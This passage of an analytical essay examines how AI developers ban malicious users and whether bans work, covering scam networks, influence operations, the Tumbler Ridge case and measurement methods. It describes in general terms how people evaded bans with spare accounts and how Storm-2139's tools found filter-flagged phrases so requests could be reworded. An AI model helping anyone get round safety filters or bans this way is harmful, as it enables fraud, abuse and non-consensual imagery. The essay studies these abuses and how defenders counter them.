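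In the case of the fake dating apps, Anthropic published three domains, the address of a proxy server and the names of several apps. It privately gave Apple and Google the identities of the apps' publishers and the technical details of how the apps got through store review. Sharing privately protects the more sensitive information but helps only the companies that receive it, which was one of the complaints about Anthropic's report on GTG-1002.

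### What the recipients can do

Social media companies can delete posts and close the accounts behind them, and a developer can help by giving them the exact text to look for. Nimmo and colleagues describe a network, probably Chinese, that posted a video falsely accusing a Pakistani activist of appearing in a pornographic film. OpenAI saw the network generate 220 comments for the video, which showed 199 comments on TikTok. With a list of the generated comments, TikTok could have searched for them and found most of the accounts that commented.

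Platforms also remove content without help from AI developers. OpenAI linked three Reddit posts to the same network. Two were no longer available, and Reddit's filters had removed at least one of them. So when a post disappears after a developer shares information, the two events may be unrelated.

App stores can stop new people from installing a harmful app, but they first have to see what it does. The studio behind the dating apps built in a component that ran only while Apple or Google was reviewing an app. The studio also renamed parts of the code in each of more than 20 versions so that the stores' similarity checks wouldn't connect them. The apps could send payments to outside companies through a built-in browser, which the studio could hide during a review. Anthropic learned some of this from the studio's technical documentation, which the stores' reviewers would not normally see.

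Deleting an app from a store usually leaves it on the phones of people who already installed it. To stop the app for them, someone has to shut down the servers it depends on. The studio ran its backend on Google Cloud, so Google could do both.

Apple and Google have both acted on outside reports about other apps. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, reported on "nudify" apps, which use AI to undress people in photos, and each company removed more than two dozen. After the group's later report, *Dangerous by Design*, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven. The second round of removals suggests that app stores don't keep such apps out after one report, much as AI developers struggle to keep out banned users.

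Security companies can add malware to their products' blocklists. With a group like GTG-20006, a block should last longer if a ban has already taken away the agents that rebuilt the group's tools. Security companies may already know some of what developers pass on. In July 2026, Microsoft published its own report on the group's method of attacking hotel guests over Wi-Fi.

Victims can change their passwords, end open sessions and look for anything the attacker left behind, but many don't know that they are victims. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to take data from roughly 200 of its customers. There may have been nothing wrong with the customers' own systems, so Anthropic may have to warn the software company, which then has to warn each customer. The company and its customers can all cut off the attacker's access, but they can't recover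 the data he has already copied.

Developers report what they shared much more often than what the recipients did with it, as these cases from Anthropic's September 2026 report illustrate:

| Case | Who received information | Reported result outside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Biology research platform | Partners, other AI companies, government authorities | Partners helped take down the relay networks, though the operator was back within days |
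| Dating apps | Apple, Google, other AI companies | No removals reported |
| Fake news videos in Bangladesh | The platforms that carried the videos, other partners | No removals reported |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Victims, industry partners, government authorities | Joint work on fixing the damage, with no results given |

### A lead from WhatsApp

OpenAI found the scam network in Poipet, Cambodia, because investigators at WhatsApp gave it a lead. WhatsApp can see how accounts behave, but it ordinarily can't read their messages because they're encrypted. OpenAI could see the scammers drafting and translating messages, so it could learn things about the fraud that WhatsApp probably couldn't.

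OpenAI published the case on 31 July 2026. It describes the scams as having three stages, which it calls the ping, the zing and the sting:

1. In the ping, the scammers contacted people on services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, often posing as someone looking for a partner or as an investment expert.
2. In the zing, they built up trust or panic, for example with romantic messages, promises of guaranteed returns or a bonus that was about to expire.
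3. In the sting, they asked for a deposit, an activation fee or payment of an invented fine, then for a screenshot to prove that the victim had paid.

The network also used ChatGPT to make images of passports, legal notices, share-purchase confirmations and trading screens. Judging by the scammers' own messages, they may have contacted hundreds of people.

OpenAI banned the accounts and shared indicators with other companies and the authorities. A messaging company could use the indicators to find more of the scammers' accounts. If they included the bank accounts the scammers named, a bank could watch for payments to those accounts. OpenAI doesn't report what any recipient did with the indicators.

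The information may have been more important for the workers than for the people they were trying to defraud. Along with other signs of trafficking, OpenAI found job advertisements offering flights, meals, accommodation and work permits to people who would come to Poipet as "chatters". Banning these users might make the scams harder to run, but it couldn't free the workers. Police might be able to, if they were willing to search the compounds.

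An earlier Cambodian case did include a removal. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a network that sent bulk texts inviting people at American phone numbers to join WhatsApp groups with names similar to a real investment firm's. One text reached an OpenAI investigator. In the groups, half a dozen accounts chatted about investing, one posing as an expert and the others as investors of varying experience. The scammers had written every part and translated the conversation from Chinese in one block.

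After WhatsApp banned the groups, the scammers wrote messages claiming that a competitor had falsely reported them, and sent one to the investigator on WhatsApp. The bans broke up the staged conversations, but the scammers still had at least one working account and knew how to reach a target. OpenAI says that it and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, each shared information that contributed to further investigation and enforcement, but it doesn't say whether its own information led to these bans.

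### A tip from OpenAI to Anthropic

When AI developers share information, they can make it harder for a banned user to switch to another company's model. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone in Kenya who had returned to ChatGPT after a ban. Anthropic began its own investigation into suspected fake political activity in Kenya and found a Claude account, which it tracks as GTG-54004.

The user supplied topics, talking points and hashtags, often with drafts, and Claude turned them into batches of exactly 50 tweets meant to sound like ordinary Kenyans. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a planned rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking apart before the 2027 election. In several sessions, Claude also built a small tool for copying the whole batch at once.

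He advertised his shop under the name "Elkins Marketer", with a link in every fifth post. Anthropic thinks the political work may have served the ruling coalition but found no evidence that the government was involved.

Anthropic removed the account and the organisation behind it, and set up detection based on the user's habits. He had lost accounts at two companies, though he could still try a third company or an open-weight model. The tweets had reached almost nobody outside the network, so the bans probably prevented little immediate harm. But Anthropic found him more than a year before the election, when he still had time to build an audience. Anthropic doesn't report whether X closed any of the accounts that posted the tweets.

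Sharing tips about users can also spread one company's mistake to others. If several developers banned everyone on a shared list, a wrongly accused user could lose access to all of their models at once and have to appeal to each company separately. Anthropic treated OpenAI's tip as a reason to investigate, and banned the user for what he had done with Claude. Investigating takes longer than copying a list, but it gives the second company a chance to notice that the first was wrong.

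### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft went to court over Storm-2139, its name for a network that could replace stolen credentials faster than anyone was likely to revoke them. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members found customers' credentials in public sources and used them to get into AI services. These included Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. The members altered what the services could do and resold the access, along with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

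Microsoft discovered the activity in July and August 2024. Some of the stolen keys belonged to companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. The network's software helped users find which phrases the safety filters flagged so they could reword their requests. It could also remove hidden data that identified an image as AI-generated.

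In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court granted a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which can last while the case continues. The orders let Microsoft seize a website the network relied on. Microsoft also took down one of the network's code repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing service it owns, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft names cybercriminals who created explicit deepfakes*.

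Seizing a website the service depended on could affect many customers at once, whichever keys they were using, while revoking a stolen key would have affected only the people using that key. Microsoft also expected the seizure to provide evidence about who ran the network.

The court unsealed Microsoft's complaint in mid-January 2025, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. Members of the network then began guessing which of them Microsoft meant. Some posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Others, apparently hoping to avoid blame, emailed the lawyers to accuse other members. One email claimed that a single proxy service had more than 3,500 users.

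In February 2025, Microsoft named four people in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam as the main developers of the tools. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It was preparing to refer members of the network to American and foreign police, because a civil court can award damages and issue orders but can't send anyone to prison.

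Microsoft saw the infighting as evidence that the lawsuit had disrupted the network and would deter its members. The infighting is good evidence that members were frightened, but much weaker evidence that customers stopped making the images, since anyone who had saved a copy of the software could look for another stolen key. A court order from Virginia also has little practical force against someone in Iran. The lawsuit's most lasting effect may be that some members can no longer rely on anonymity, an effect that banning their accounts would not have had.

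### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Someone who plans to attack people with a gun may need nothing from an AI model, so banning them may do little to protect anyone. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before killing herself, according to the German broadcaster DW. About 25 people were injured. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months before the attack without telling the police.

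OpenAI explained its decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. According to O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. They concluded that the user had broken OpenAI's rules, but saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, which was OpenAI's threshold for telling the police.

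The ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT either. She had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had released her name, as paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) also reported. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who came back, but it had missed her. O'Leary says OpenAI gave the second account to the police after finding it, but doesn't say when the shooter opened it or what she used it for.

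The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI also met with provincial officials the day after the attack, in a meeting arranged beforehand. The province says OpenAI didn't mention its concerns about the shooter at that meeting and asked for an RCMP contact a day later, Seek Your Sounds reported. If so, OpenAI had banned her over possible violence without knowing whom to call in her part of Canada.

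#### What OpenAI changed

Before it wrote the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for telling the police. Its reviewers had recognised that a user might be about to commit violence without ever discussing the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help them with difficult cases. O'Leary says that under the new criteria, OpenAI would tell the police about the account it banned in June 2025.

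She dates some of this work to several months before the letter, so it may have begun before the shooting. If the looser criteria were in place by then, OpenAI evidently hadn't gone back and applied them to this account. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March, Solomon asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to have the company reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. This would be a lot of work, but without it, changing the criteria does nothing about dangerous people the company has already reviewed.

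OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at finding banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds its automated systems use to detect possible violence. Solomon said ministers had left their meeting with OpenAI disappointed by the lack of "concrete changes", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. The Logic reported that ministers would impose changes through two new bills, on privacy and online harms, if the company didn't make them itself. Altman later apologised to the town. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

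We can't know whether a referral in June would have prevented the attack. The police might have found too little to act on, or the risk might have seemed to pass during the next eight months. But the police could have looked into things OpenAI couldn't, such as whether she had access to guns. And after the ban, OpenAI would see no more conversations on the one account it knew about. A developer that bans someone who may be violent may not learn anything more about them, so it has good reason to decide at the same time whether to refer them to the police.

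### The costs of telling the police

OpenAI argues that the threshold should be high because mistaken referrals also hurt people. Seek Your Sounds reported the company's concern that police turning up at a user's home can be distressing. People write violent stories, ask about crimes they have seen in the news and, in anger, threaten things they would never do. People with violent thoughts may also be less willing to talk about them, and so less likely to find help, if they expect the police to read the conversation.

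Attackers are so rare that even an accurate system would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. An automated system flags 90 of those 100, but it wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users, or about 10,000 people. Fewer than 1% of the flagged users are planning an attack.

Human reviewers could improve this considerably. If they dismissed 99 per cent of the false alarms and passed on 90 per cent of the real ones, the police would receive 181 names, 81 of them attackers and 100 of them innocent people. The company would still miss 19 attackers. Looser criteria would catch some of the 19 but add more innocent people to the list. These numbers are invented, but any company with hundreds of millions of users has to make the same trade-off.

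Privacy laws also commonly restrict developers from disclosing personal information without consent, except in emergencies when someone's life is in danger. Sharing the domain of a scam website rarely causes a problem, but sharing months of a person's conversations might. The emergency exception applies more clearly to an imminent attack than to a vague worry, so a developer that loosens its criteria for sharing information may find it harder to rely on that exception.

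The local police are sometimes the wrong people to tell. The consultant in Mali built his surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, and a Chinese cyber police unit was using Claude to monitor dissidents. Reporting these users to their own governments would be useless at best, and could endanger the people being watched if the developer handed over those people's names. Canadian ministers can reasonably demand a direct line between OpenAI and the RCMP, but a developer would be wrong to offer one to every police force.

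Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, thinks regulation should start with transparency. He wants companies such as OpenAI to publish their standards for doing more than flagging content or banning a user, along with annual totals of their disclosures to governments and police. If the public thought the threshold for further action was too high, the government could develop a common one for all companies.

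Publishing the threshold would help careful attackers avoid it, just as publishing indicators helps hackers. A company could reduce this risk by explaining its general criteria without listing the words and patterns its systems look for. The annual totals should be safer still, since learning that a company referred, say, 200 people to the police last year wouldn't help an attacker avoid a referral.

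## How well the effect of bans can be measured

A developer can count the accounts it has closed, but the count doesn't measure how much harm the bans prevented. Working that out would require knowing how many malicious users the developer never finds, how long banned users stay out, what they do in the meantime, and how much harm they would have done if they had kept their accounts.

Nobody can directly observe what a banned user would have done without the ban. If a propagandist posts less after losing his account, he may have been about to stop anyway because the election was over or his client had stopped paying. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), a paper on digital influence, describes the same problem with influence campaigns. It argues that the only rigorous way to assess a campaign is to compare what people did with what they would probably have done without the campaign.

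The threat reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cover very little of this:

| What someone would need to know | What the developers' reports offer |
|---|---|
| How many malicious users go undetected | No estimate |
| How long banned users stay out | A few cases, such as the research platform that returned within days |
| What they do in the meantime | Occasional sightings of an operation's later posts or websites |
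| What harm would have occurred without the ban | No estimate, though sometimes a judgement that the developer acted early |

Anthropic's half-yearly totals of bans and appeals don't fill these gaps. A rise in bans could mean more misuse, better detection, or the same people losing more throwaway accounts.

### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised what each user had done and matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attack techniques under 14 tactics, such as scouting a target, breaking in and stealing data. They recorded 13,873 actions and found examples of every tactic.

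Most of the users wanted help preparing attacks. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), 560 of them (67.3 per cent) used AI to write malware or similar tools. Only 54 (6.5 per cent) used it for lateral movement, moving from one computer to another inside a network after breaking in.

The researchers also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. They added the points instead of multiplying them so that someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would stand out rather than score zero. The score therefore measures how worrying the misuse was. It doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed or measure the harm done.

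The share of users who scored medium or higher rose from about 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may have contributed to the rise, but they also saw more users asking for help inside networks they had already entered. Account discovery, in which an attacker looks for valid accounts on a system, rose by 8.9 per cent, while phishing fell by 8.6 per cent. This fits their view that attackers increasingly use AI in the later stages of an attack. But these figures come from the same accounts as the risk scores, so a change in which users Anthropic caught could have affected all of them.

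#### What a sample of caught users can't show

The researchers also say that the number of attackers using AI is growing. Their percentages can't establish this, because the share of dangerous users can rise while the total number of users falls. Even the rise in the share may come from changes in detection, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose 9,000 people use a model to write malware and 1,000 use it to move through networks, and neither number changes during the year. Halfway through, the developer gets better at spotting the second group:

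| | Actual users | Caught in first half | Caught in second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware writers | 9,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Network intruders | 1,000 | 50 | 200 |
| Intruders as a share of the total | 10% | 5.3% | 18.2% |

The intruders' share of caught users more than triples, although nobody has changed what they do. Neither half's figure gives the true share, and the developer can't correct the figures without knowing how many users it missed in each group.

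This problem will probably affect any follow-up to Anthropic's study. The company has expanded its detection to catch the behaviour associated with high risk scores. That is a sensible way to protect people, but it may mean the next sample contains more high-risk users even if such users are no more common than before.

The way Anthropic chose the 832 accounts may also distort the results. It selected them from a larger group banned for cyber misuse, keeping only those it knew enough about to map. A user banned after two requests would presumably leave too little to map, so the sample may underrepresent users whom Anthropic stopped quickly.

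It is also unclear how many people were behind the 832 accounts. Guru and colleagues seem to treat each account as a separate actor, but the Bangladeshi fake news operator had 29. If a few attackers had many accounts in the sample, their habits would strongly affect the percentages.

The study can still help Anthropic decide what to look for. GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-scoring users, so counting techniques would have been a poor way to find it. But the study follows users only up to the ban. It doesn't show whether they came back, switched models or gave up, so it can't be used to measure what the bans achieved.

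### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic often use the Breakout Scale to report how far an influence operation's content spread. Nimmo (2020) proposed the scale in *The Breakout Scale* as a way to compare operations while they are still running. He later co-wrote OpenAI's October 2025 threat report.

Nimmo thought researchers couldn't measure the impact of a live operation directly, partly because they rarely know what it is meant to achieve. In May 2016, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, secretly organised two opposing rallies over an Islamic centre in Houston. Fewer than a dozen people came to one and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. Without knowing whether the Russians wanted a crowd or a fight, outsiders can't say whether they succeeded. Measuring a change in public opinion would take repeated polling, and many other things affect opinion at the same time.

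The scale instead tracks something researchers can see, which is whether a message moves beyond the community where the operators planted it:

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | It stays on one platform and in one community |
| Two | It reaches new communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without reaching new communities |
| Three | It reaches new communities on several platforms |
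| Four | Mainstream media repeat it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people repeat it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

A high category doesn't prove that an operation changed anyone's mind. For example, a politician may repeat a false claim in a debate and everyone else may reject it. A low category describes an operation only at the time researchers assign it. According to Nimmo, the Internet Research Agency's operation had spread little in September 2014 but had reached the level of policy impact by late 2016.

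#### The two campaigns OpenAI reported in June 2026

OpenAI used the scale in its June report on the two Chinese clusters. It named the campaign about electricity prices "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. The other campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons criticising US trade and technology policy. Its operators asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but not Xi Jinping.

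OpenAI put "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One because it found activity on only one platform and no sign that it had spread further. Most of the posts got little or no visible engagement. OpenAI doesn't give "Data Center Bandwagon" a separate category, but it found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity. It says the operators posted on several platforms, which would make the campaign Category Two under Nimmo's definitions. The difference between these two categories may therefore depend only on whether an operator opened an account on a second website.

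Companies also seem to apply the scale inconsistently. Anthropic rated the Bangladeshi fake news operation Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence that they had reached a wider audience. It rated the Turkish company's Malaysian election platform Category Two because its accounts and fake news site also operated on several platforms but did not reach real communities. On the published evidence, Category Two seems to fit both.

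#### Operations that don't need a large audience

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a conference paper, argues that the scale suits operations that try to go viral but works poorly for those that don't need wide exposure. It cites Anthropic, which said in April 2025 that researchers needed new ways to assess operations that build relationships and join communities.

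One of Anthropic's later cases illustrates the problem. Anthropic linked a group it calls GTG-84006 to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition movement. The group had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by an activist and then impersonate him in live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

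Anthropic rated the operation Category Two. The rating may fairly describe how the operation's public posts spread, but it is a poor measure of the danger to a person in Iran who confided in someone posing as a friend. A ban that ended those conversations could have protected people even if it did not change the rating.

There is no agreed alternative framework. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact* compares several others and notes that they use different terms for impact, such as "effect" and "effectiveness". A developer that switched frameworks might therefore measure something different.

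### Whether low engagement means that a ban worked

When a developer bans an influence operation and reports that hardly anyone saw its posts, the ban may not be the reason, because most such operations fail anyway. Two operations failed to gain popularity without an AI company banning them. Nimmo describes a Polish campaign in 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and fell back to zero within a couple of hours. A pro-Chinese network called Spamouflage Dragon had hundreds of accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but all the reactions to its posts came from its own accounts.

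Suppose a developer bans 100 campaigns, of which 90 would have failed anyway. If the bans stop half of the other ten, the developer sees 95 failures, but only five of them are due to the bans. Even if researchers could find 100 similar campaigns that nobody had banned, a difference between 95 failures and 90 could easily arise by chance.

A ban also can't explain why people ignored posts that were online before it. The articles on LKM Company's fake news sites attracted little visible engagement, so the network's small audience probably had more to do with the articles than with Anthropic's ban. It is also harder to credit OpenAI with what later happened to some of the accounts in its June report, because X seems to have suspended them independently.

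Banning a campaign with no audience can still be worthwhile. The Internet Research Agency's growth between 2014 and 2016 suggests that an operation can be obscure for a long time before it matters, and stopping one like it early could justify many bans on campaigns that would have failed anyway. But a developer can't show that it stopped such an operation by pointing to the campaign's low engagement.

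### Reports that companies write about themselves

Most of what outsiders know about banned users comes from the companies that banned them. These companies choose which cases to publish, so readers can't use the published cases to work out where misuse comes from. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) counts six weapons cases in Anthropic's September report: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. China's share of these cases may differ from its share of all attempts to build weapons with Claude.

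The companies also have a stake in what they report. OpenAI needs data centres, and its June report calls them a foundation of American technological leadership. OpenAI was also investigating an attack on itself, because a network on X connected to "Tech and Tariffs" was spreading false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen.

OpenAI acknowledges that people have legitimate concerns about energy prices, and screenshots of the posts support its account. But OpenAI benefits if readers associate opposition to data centres with Chinese propaganda. Few people engaged with the campaign, so OpenAI's report may well have made more people aware of it than the posts did.

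Anthropic has an interest in showing that its safeguards work. It says it found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, and that safeguards greatly limit what these models will do for an attacker. The safeguards may well be the reason it found none, but it could also be that fewer attackers had access to these models, or that investigators missed some cases.

Commercial interest can encourage companies to understate misuse as well as exaggerate it. A company may prefer not to tell customers that someone used its product to help break into a hospital, and it has little reason to report that a banned user returned and went unnoticed for months. Readers can't easily tell whether the reports overstate the problem in some areas and understate it in others.

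Outsiders can check parts of the reports, and both Microsoft and Forbidden Stories have published findings that match some of Anthropic's. Matching findings help confirm that an operation existed, but they don't show how the ban affected it. Critics of the GTG-1002 report complained that it didn't give them technical traces to look for.

#### Why developers withhold details

Developers have good reasons to keep some information private. In the biology cases, Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and specific agents, according to The Next Web. Publishing a list of agents and the methods that got past a classifier could help others who want to try the same thing. Describing how investigators recognised a user may show that user what to change, and naming victims can embarrass them or attract more attackers.

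These reasons apply much less to general statistics. An attacker would learn little from knowing that a developer takes a median of 12 days to ban people like him, or that it recognises a fifth of banned users on a new account within three months. These figures might embarrass the developer, but that is a weaker reason to withhold them. If a narrow breakdown would reveal a particular investigation, the developer could publish figures for broad categories, such as fraud or hacking.

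### What researchers learned from police takedowns

Researchers have measured takedowns more carefully in the market for DDoS attacks, which flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services known as booters sell these attacks for as little as a few dollars a month, and their customers include teenagers trying to disrupt school exams or disconnect opponents from online games. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied what happened after police seized booters' websites in two waves.

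On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized the domains of 48 of the largest booters, taking about half of the market offline. A second wave, on 5 May 2023, hit 11 booters, nine of which had come back after the first seizures. British police also set up fake booters that warned people after they tried to register.

The researchers collected two years of weekly attack counts from four sources. Two were networks of honeypots, decoy machines that record attempts to misuse them. The third was NETSCOUT, a company whose customers report attacks on their networks. For the fourth, the researchers visited 207 booters every Monday and copied the number of attacks each claimed to have carried out.

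They then used an interrupted time series, which uses past trends and the time of year to estimate how many attacks to expect, and tests whether the number changes after an event. The weekly counts in the table are the researchers' figures, and the percentages are calculated from those counts and their model's coefficients.

| Source | Weekly attacks before the first wave | After | Fall | Fall after adjusting for trend and season |
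|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
| NETSCOUT, attacks of the type most associated with booters | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
| Booters' own figures | 55 million | 45 million | 18% | 13% |

Vu and colleagues summarise the effect as a fall of 20 to 40 per cent. The fall was statistically significant in all four datasets, but its size is quite uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the Hopscotch honeypots runs from about 3 to 62 per cent.

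Even these estimates may be too high because attacks often decline around Christmas. Two of the four datasets also showed a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The effect lasted at most about six weeks. The second wave had no clear effect on the number of attacks.

#### Why counting visits would have misled the police

The effect looks different when measured by the booters' websites rather than by attack counts. After the first wave, 25 of the 48 booters returned, half of them within 19 hours. After the second, all 11 returned. But the booters that returned after the first wave got 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits on their new websites than on their old ones.

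The attack counts recovered, perhaps because customers had gone to new services or found other ways to attack. *Taking Down Booters*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the study, attributes the recovery to a scattering of smaller services. If the police had looked only at those websites, they could have missed the recovery and concluded that the operation was a lasting success.

An AI developer may notice that a banned user's traffic has disappeared, but it can't see whether that person has switched to another company's model or to an open-weight one. A fall in misuse on its own service therefore doesn't show that misuse has fallen overall.

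The speed of the booters' return also resembles what AI developers report. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), a study of an earlier takedown in December 2018, found that one booter was active on a new domain within days. The researchers' old login still worked on the new website. The operators had registered its domain six months before the seizure, much as some users of Claude kept spare accounts.

#### How far the comparison holds

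Police closed the booters and arrested some of the people running them, while an AI developer usually closes a customer's account and keeps serving everyone else. Vu and colleagues found some evidence that the police campaign made people more afraid of using booters, and a few operators decided to leave the business. A ban carries less threat of prison, and losing a Claude account is unlikely to worry a Russian intelligence officer as much.

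Other differences could make AI bans more effective. One booter is often a good substitute for another, but a banned AI user may have to accept a weaker model or rebuild his tools. He may also be easier to recognise, because he has to tell the model what he wants. Since some differences could make AI bans more effective and others less, there is no good reason to expect their effects to last six weeks too.

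The harm is also harder to count. Honeypots can record DDoS attacks whichever service sends them, but no equivalent records every phishing email or piece of malware made with AI. The traffic from a DDoS attack ends with the attack, but phishing emails and malware made before a ban can still be used after it, so a study of AI bans would need to distinguish them from new ones.

Vu and colleagues still think that short disruptions are useful, especially during school holidays, when attacks usually increase. A brief AI ban could also matter if it came just before an election or during a break-in. To find out, researchers would have to measure harm at the time of the ban as well as over the following months.

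### Data that would answer the question

Time to ban is probably the easiest measure to start with, because investigators who understand a case can look back for the first clear misuse. For each kind of misuse, a developer could publish the median time and the time it took to ban 90 per cent of the users it caught. An average alone would hide the few users who carried on for months.

Return rates are harder to measure because a developer can count only the users it recognises. It could estimate how many it misses by hiring testers to get banned and then try to return. Suppose it bans 200 operators and recognises 30 of them on new accounts within 90 days. If it recognises 60 out of 100 returning testers, it might estimate that 50 operators returned (30 ÷ 0.6), or 25 per cent. This assumes that the testers hide about as well as the real operators, which would be doubtful if the operators were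 spies.

To estimate how much misuse goes undetected, investigators could review a random sample of all accounts, whether or not a classifier had flagged them. If one account in 10,000 is malicious, a sample of 100,000 would contain only about ten malicious accounts, and reviewing the rest would invade many people's privacy for little information. Investigators could review fewer accounts by sampling more heavily from those with weak warning signs, then adjusting the results for the uneven sampling. They still couldn't read conversations from customers with zero data retention.

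Follow-up audits could establish what banned operations do next. Anthropic says it can provide the full list of LKM Company's fake news domains separately. If it also published the date of the ban, outsiders could count new articles before and after it, much as Vu and colleagues counted attacks. A drop that lasted for months would be good evidence of disruption. If publication continued at the same rate, researchers could look for signs that LKM had switched to another model. Social media companies could also report, 30 and 90 days after a ban, whether accounts connected to the operation were still posting.

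Researchers would also need something to compare the banned users with. When British police bought search adverts warning that DDoS attacks were illegal, attacks on UK targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. Researchers could use the trend in other countries as a rough guide to what might have happened without the adverts.

Such a comparison is harder to find for AI bans, because deliberately leaving half of all known hackers online would be indefensible. But some bans are delayed for reasons unrelated to the operation, such as a backlog of cases, so researchers could compare operations that lost access early with similar ones that lost it late. A developer could also randomly assign less dangerous offenders, such as spam marketers, to different kinds of ban. For example, it could close the accounts of two groups but require identity checks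 from only one when its members tried to return, then compare how many from each group came back.

Outside researchers would have to see some confidential data to check any of this. Vu and colleagues didn't name the booters they studied, because naming them could have sent them customers, but other researchers can apply for much of the data through the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre under a licence. AI developers could make similar arrangements for account histories, with names and dangerous technical details removed. Auditors would need a random sample of all bans, since a developer that picked the cases itself could leave out bans that achieved nothing.
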